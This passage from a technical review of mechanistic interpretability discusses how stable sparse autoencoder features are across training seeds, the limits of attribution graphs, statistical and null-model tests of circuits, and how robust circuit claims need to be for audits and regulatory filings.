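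| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among the TopK SAEs, those that reconstructed better were less stable, but JumpReLU matched the best of them on reconstruction with fewer unstable features. More training improved stability only to a limited extent, and about 8 per cent of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

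Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and still did much less damage to the model's predictions. The unstable features from different runs also spanned nearly the same low-dimensional subspace, but with different axes, much as a modeller can describe one signalling model with different parameters.

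Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether features will recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on five million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29 per cent.

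### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the smaller dictionary had been missing the new feature's information, while a rise meant that the feature duplicated something already there.

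Larger dictionaries contained both new features and features similar to those in smaller dictionaries. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other features were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary, and some resembled several of its features at once.

Leask and colleagues examined these combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE had 2,304 features and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the 49,152 directions it was trained on. Many large-dictionary features are therefore at least partly combinations, but almost half of the variance remains unexplained.

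### When a dictionary is unique

Under some conditions, sparse data do determine the dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the spark condition. A dictionary meets this condition at sparsity k if no two different codes, each with at most k active features, produce the same activity.

A dictionary with directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square" meets the condition if only one feature can be active at a time, but not if two can, because the vector (1, 1) could then be either "blue" plus "square" or "blue square" alone.

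Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two dictionaries that both meet the condition. If both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of examples exactly, with at most k active features each time, they must be the same apart from the order and scaling of their features. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with this many examples:

k × (number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary)²

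For 16 features with three active, this is 940,800 examples. For the 16,384 features and k = 64 in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. Fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from 16 known features, and TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on activity from a language model reached an average similarity of 0.80. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that careful training can make features consistent. But the average would also be 0.80 if 60 per cent of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, so many features could still be mismatched. TopK's advantage in the synthetic test may also not carry over to real models, because the SAE in that test had the right number of features and the right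 k, which nobody knows for a language model. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU with a penalty, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

Real activity can violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **Inexact reconstruction.** The TopK SAEs in the table leave about 10 to 14 per cent of the variance unexplained.
- **Overlapping directions.** Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Different pairs of directions in a plane can produce the same point, so the spark condition fails.
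- **Rare concepts.** Word frequencies have a long tail, so the data contain few examples of many concepts.

Even if there is a unique best dictionary, SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different features, because training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the many local optima of the loss. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on when two SAEs converge to the same features assumes that the best solution is unique and that training approaches it.

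### From features to attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activity in a layer but not how the model computed it. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

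ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(m→ℓ) a_m, summed over all layers m up to ℓ

where a_m lists the strengths of the features that read from layer m.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a transcoder of ten million features. The modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they added the transcoder's errors back in and held the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The output then matched the original exactly, but this is not evidence for the features because the error terms guarantee the match.

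With those values fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × (e_t · J d_s)

Here a_s is the strength of s, d_s is the direction s writes, and e_t is the direction t reads. The matrix J describes how the rest of the network carries a signal from s to t. For a cross-layer feature, the term in brackets is a sum over the layers it writes to. If a_s is 2 and the term in brackets is 0.3, s adds 0.6 to the input of t.

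An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune about 90 per cent of the nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-2B in a joint account by several laboratories that reproduced many of the original findings. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activates features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

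### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder's errors appear in a graph as error nodes, which affect later nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one published example, the score for paths that run from the prompt to the output entirely through features was 0.61 out of 1 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

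The graphs also don't explain attention, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model found the right word, which is what the induction heads in the copying circuits do. In a companion paper on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

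Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

### Comparing graphs across seeds

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests how much of a graph stays the same when the seed changes. Li trained TopK SAEs with six seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and calculated the connections between the layers' features. A graph scores 1 if it reproduces another seed's graph exactly and 0 if it does no better than an empty graph.

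| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole graph, each feature paired with at most one other | 0.22 |
| Whole graph, each feature rewritten as a combination of a few others | 0.57 |
| Active features only, rewritten using all of the other seed's features | 0.85 |
| Active features only, rewritten using only the other seed's active features | 0.47 |

The two seeds therefore contain much of the same information about the connections, but they divide it among different features. The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes mainly from features that just missed the TopK cutoff. Restoring the 10 per cent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the drop, while restoring a random 10 per cent recovered 11 per cent. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it can change substantially when a feature falls just below the cutoff instead of just above it.

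These graphs cover one step between neighbouring layers of a small model. They use SAEs instead of cross-layer transcoders, so the scores may not apply to a full graph from prompt to answer.

The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, and they acknowledge that if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph would misdescribe its mechanism.

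### Claims that survive a change of dictionary

The most secure findings are the measured effects of interventions on the original model. If adding a direction to the model's activations changes its answer from "Austin" to something else, that remains true regardless of which dictionary suggested the direction. This effect doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's basic units.

Predictions about features are weaker evidence about behaviour. Li improved the graphs' predictions of which features an intervention switches on or off, cutting the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li inserted the predicted feature strengths into the model on a subject–verb agreement task, the improved predictions produced a larger output error (0.285) than either the original predictions (0.146) or assuming no change (0.237).

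Coarse groups of features should be more stable across seeds than single features, because the same subspaces recur even when the axes within them differ. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. In such cases, they group related features by hand and usually intervene on whole groups. They did not measure how coherent the groups are, so another analyst might group the features differently.

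Changing the method can change even the coarse account. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, as in the clock algorithms, but attribution graphs of the same task show features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry.

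Claims about individual features need the most checking. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. At k = 64, six statistics from a single training run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, so analysts may be able to identify unstable features without training many autoencoders.

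A plausible description of a feature does not show that the network learned it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated descriptions of the features could still score highly, but very few of the features reappeared with another seed.

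## How to measure confidence in a circuit claim

Different circuit claims need different amounts of evidence. Showing that some heads affect an answer takes much less evidence than showing that the model computes the answer in a particular way. The table lists five kinds of claim. The first four are ordered from easiest to hardest to support, and the fifth can extend any of them.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Explanations to exclude |
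|---|---|---|
| This component affects this behaviour on these inputs | Ablating it changes the output more than ablating comparable components does | Damage from unnatural activity; compensation by other components |
| This subgraph suffices | It reproduces the model's answers on new prompts of the same kind, and random subgraphs of the same size don't | A lenient score; a favourable type of ablation |
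| This subgraph is the only one | Searches that exclude parts of it find nothing as good | Duplicate components; backup routes |
| This algorithm is what the network runs | Changing each step has the predicted effect, and rival algorithms fail the same test | A rival that nobody tested; a mapping flexible enough to compute the answer itself |
| This account will hold on new inputs | Predictions made in advance for other kinds of input | A second mechanism that the original prompts didn't trigger |

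*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a component's average effect has a single value once the researcher has fixed the model, the inputs and the intervention. That value doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that component, because another component may be able to do the same job.

To test whether a circuit is unique, a researcher could exclude one connection, search again, and see whether the best circuit without it is worse. This borrows the idea behind the profile likelihood. New kinds of intervention also help, because if at least one explanation passes every test exactly, adding a test can only shorten the list of explanations that do.

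Compact proofs can support claims about the algorithm in a small network, but not yet in a language model. The fifth claim is most likely to fail when someone looks for counterexamples. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits did poorly on prompts chosen to make them fail.

### Null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives.

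*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for neural networks. The researcher runs the whole method on null models, which are networks that can't contain the proposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. With B null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models scores as high, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

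The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activity:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies.
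- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representations of the words already explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, whereas the trained layers improved it slightly, so the last layers clearly beat the null models.

BERT's layers may still contain the information despite the first two results. The words themselves carry much of it, and layers with random weights pass it on. A comparison with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input.

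Random weights are an easy baseline for a circuit to beat, and a random circuit of the same size is often a more useful comparison. Mahale's study of the indirect-object task shows why the size has to match. Overall, pairs of random circuits led to conflicting statements 67.7 per cent of the time, less often than pairs of discovered circuits. But large random circuits touch every component of the model, so they all lead to the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, pairs of random circuits conflict more often, on average, than pairs of discovered ones.

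### Testing a fixed circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit's share has to be between 40 and 60 per cent.
2. Independence: after the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
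3. Minimality: every connection should matter. To find out what an irrelevant connection looks like, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from each. A real connection should have a larger effect than 90 per cent of these.

They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of which came from transformers that Tracr had compiled from code. Among the others, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit predicts a later year.

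| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed were still far better than random ones. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

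Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant difference or relationship. A poor circuit could therefore pass if the test used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, so anyone who reports a pass should also report the smallest difference the test could have detected.

The damage from removing a circuit can also be misleading. In both GPT-2 small circuits, replacing the circuit's activity with values from altered prompts did more harm than replacing the whole model's activity. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues used zeros as the replacement values.

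Different scores can also disagree about the same circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compared several discovery methods on the indirect-object task:

| Method | Patching score | Faithfulness with zero ablation | Published heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP, another variant | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

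Three methods have a perfect patching score, and the least faithful of them recovers the most published heads. Someone who saw only one measure could choose any of the three methods, which is a good reason to report several measures.

The last column also needs caution. The published indirect-object circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests, so agreement with it doesn't establish that a circuit is correct. But *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, treats recovering published components as evidence that a circuit is genuine.

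### Repeating the search

Tests of a fixed circuit don't show whether a second search would find the same one. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the variation in their error. They suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and stress that this figure is tentative. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share about 89 per cent of their connections.

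Few of the circuits discussed so far would qualify. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap circuits fell well short, and the average overlap was just under 0.8 even when they used freshly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts instead. The threshold is a convention, and the overlap means little without the circuit's size and faithfulness. A circuit with a single connection can pass easily, and the copying circuits in Pythia would fail even though they seemed to share a mechanism.

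A bootstrap also varies only the prompts. In Mahale's study, fixing the random seed used to select the prompts lowered the rate of conflicting statements by 0.1 percentage points, far less than fixing the evaluation metric did. Bootstrapping alone would have missed most of that disagreement.

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to disclose their settings and to vary the counterfactual inputs, the altered prompts that supply the replacement activity. They made such inputs for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to each token's representation, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, in relative terms, at a strength of about 0.2. If a circuit appears at only some strengths, it supports claims about those strengths but not the others.

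A researcher can publish the whole collection of circuits instead of choosing one, and report how often each connection appears. Méloux and colleagues regard such a collection as a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits.

Running time depends on the method. In *CircuitKIT*'s comparison, finding and evaluating a circuit in GPT-2 small took 66 seconds with EAP and 3,322 seconds with ACDC. A hundred repetitions would take under two hours with EAP but almost four days with ACDC.

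### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher extracts a circuit for the indirect-object task ten times, using a separate set of prompts each time and keeping 60 connections. All the numbers in this example are invented. Across the ten circuits, 120 different connections appear:

| Group | Extractions that include the connection | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 9 or 10 | 40 |
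| Middle | 4 to 8 | 10 |
| Periphery | 1 to 3 | 70 |

On average, two of the circuits share 44 connections, so their Jaccard index is about 44/76, or 0.58. The circuits miss the proposed threshold even though about two-thirds of each one comes from the core. The researcher then tests the groups on new prompts:

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full model | 95% |
| Extracted circuits alone, on average | 90% |
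| Core alone | 62% |
| Core and middle group | 88% |
| 40 random connections alone | 2% |
| Full model without the core | 4% |
| Full model without 40 random connections | 94% |

A careful author could write:

> Forty connections appeared in at least nine of our ten extractions. On new sentences from the same templates, replacing their activity with its value on sentences without a repeated name lowered accuracy from 95 to 4 per cent. These connections alone reached only 62 per cent accuracy, so the model also needs connections outside this core.

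The sentence makes the first kind of claim about the core as a group and rejects the second. It doesn't name an algorithm or say that the core is unique, because the researcher tested neither.

Ten extractions are too few to estimate reliably how often each connection appears. If the extractions are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of a connection that appears in nine of them is 55 to almost 100 per cent. For a connection that appears in three, it is 7 to 65 per cent, so the two intervals overlap. A connection that appears in 90 of 100 extractions has a narrower interval, from 82 to 95 per cent.

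### Planted circuits

A method with a consistent bias could return the same wrong core every time. Repeating the search wouldn't reveal the mistake, but testing the method on a network with a known circuit might. Tracr can compile such networks, but most of their weights are zero, so success on them may not carry over to trained networks.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, with more realistic weights than those Tracr compiles. One was a simplified indirect-object circuit, and the rest came from Tracr programs. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component, then trained the transformer so that patching the component had the same effect as changing the step. They also penalized any change in the output when they patched a component outside the circuit, because without this penalty other components still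 influenced the answer.

On 16 of these models, ACDC recovered the planted connections better than EAP and about as well as EAP-IG. It also clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a model to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

Testing a method on a planted circuit can show that it fails on an easy case, but success doesn't validate a particular circuit in a language model. Each model with a planted circuit performs only one task, and its training discourages the backup routes that make circuits in language models ambiguous. Zero-ablating components outside the circuit also had some effect, which Gupta and colleagues say may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct.

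Planted circuits can be used to test faithfulness scores as well as search methods. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some parts of planted and published circuits to create alternatives of equal size. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. In one model, the worse circuit scored higher under zero ablation in 72 per cent of comparisons with the planted one. These higher-scoring circuits agreed with the model less often, by an average of 61 percentage points. When the ablated activity was replaced with activity from other prompts instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1 per cent of comparisons.

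The problem also affected circuits that four discovery methods found in pretrained models. Even when the replacement activity came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs. These differences averaged only one or two percentage points. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three replacements each, so one point is about three answers in 300, and chance probably explains some of the reversals. Their measure of behaviour also involves ablation, so it isn't a neutral standard. But chance can't explain a gap of 61 points, and a search that maximizes a score with such a bias could consistently find the wrong circuit.

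### Audits and regulatory filings

The EU AI Act requires the documentation for high-risk systems to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". Neither phrase mentions circuits, but a provider might offer a circuit as evidence.

In Mahale's study, the most common statement attributed the indirect-object behaviour mainly to GPT-2 small's early layers. The second most common, with 28 per cent of the total, attributed it to the late layers. A provider could file either statement after a defensible analysis. It would be safer to file the measured effect of removing named components, with the prompts and type of ablation specified, because a second analyst could repeat the intervention and check the number.

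In a safety audit, what a circuit claim must establish depends on the decision it will inform. An auditor who wants to use a component's activity as a warning sign needs evidence that the activity tracks the behaviour on new inputs, but not that the circuit is unique. Someone who plans to disable a dangerous ability by removing a circuit has to rule out other routes to the same behaviour, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The most direct check is to remove the circuit and then try hard to elicit the behaviour. Circuit discovery gives the least support to claims that a model lacks some mechanism, because the search may have missed it.

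In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers develop shared guidelines for such audits, such as using random baselines, testing on a broader range of inputs and reporting negative cases. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want the requirements to be minimal and open to revision. They also propose recording which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If researchers later found that a type of ablation was misleading, auditors could identify the claims that relied on it.
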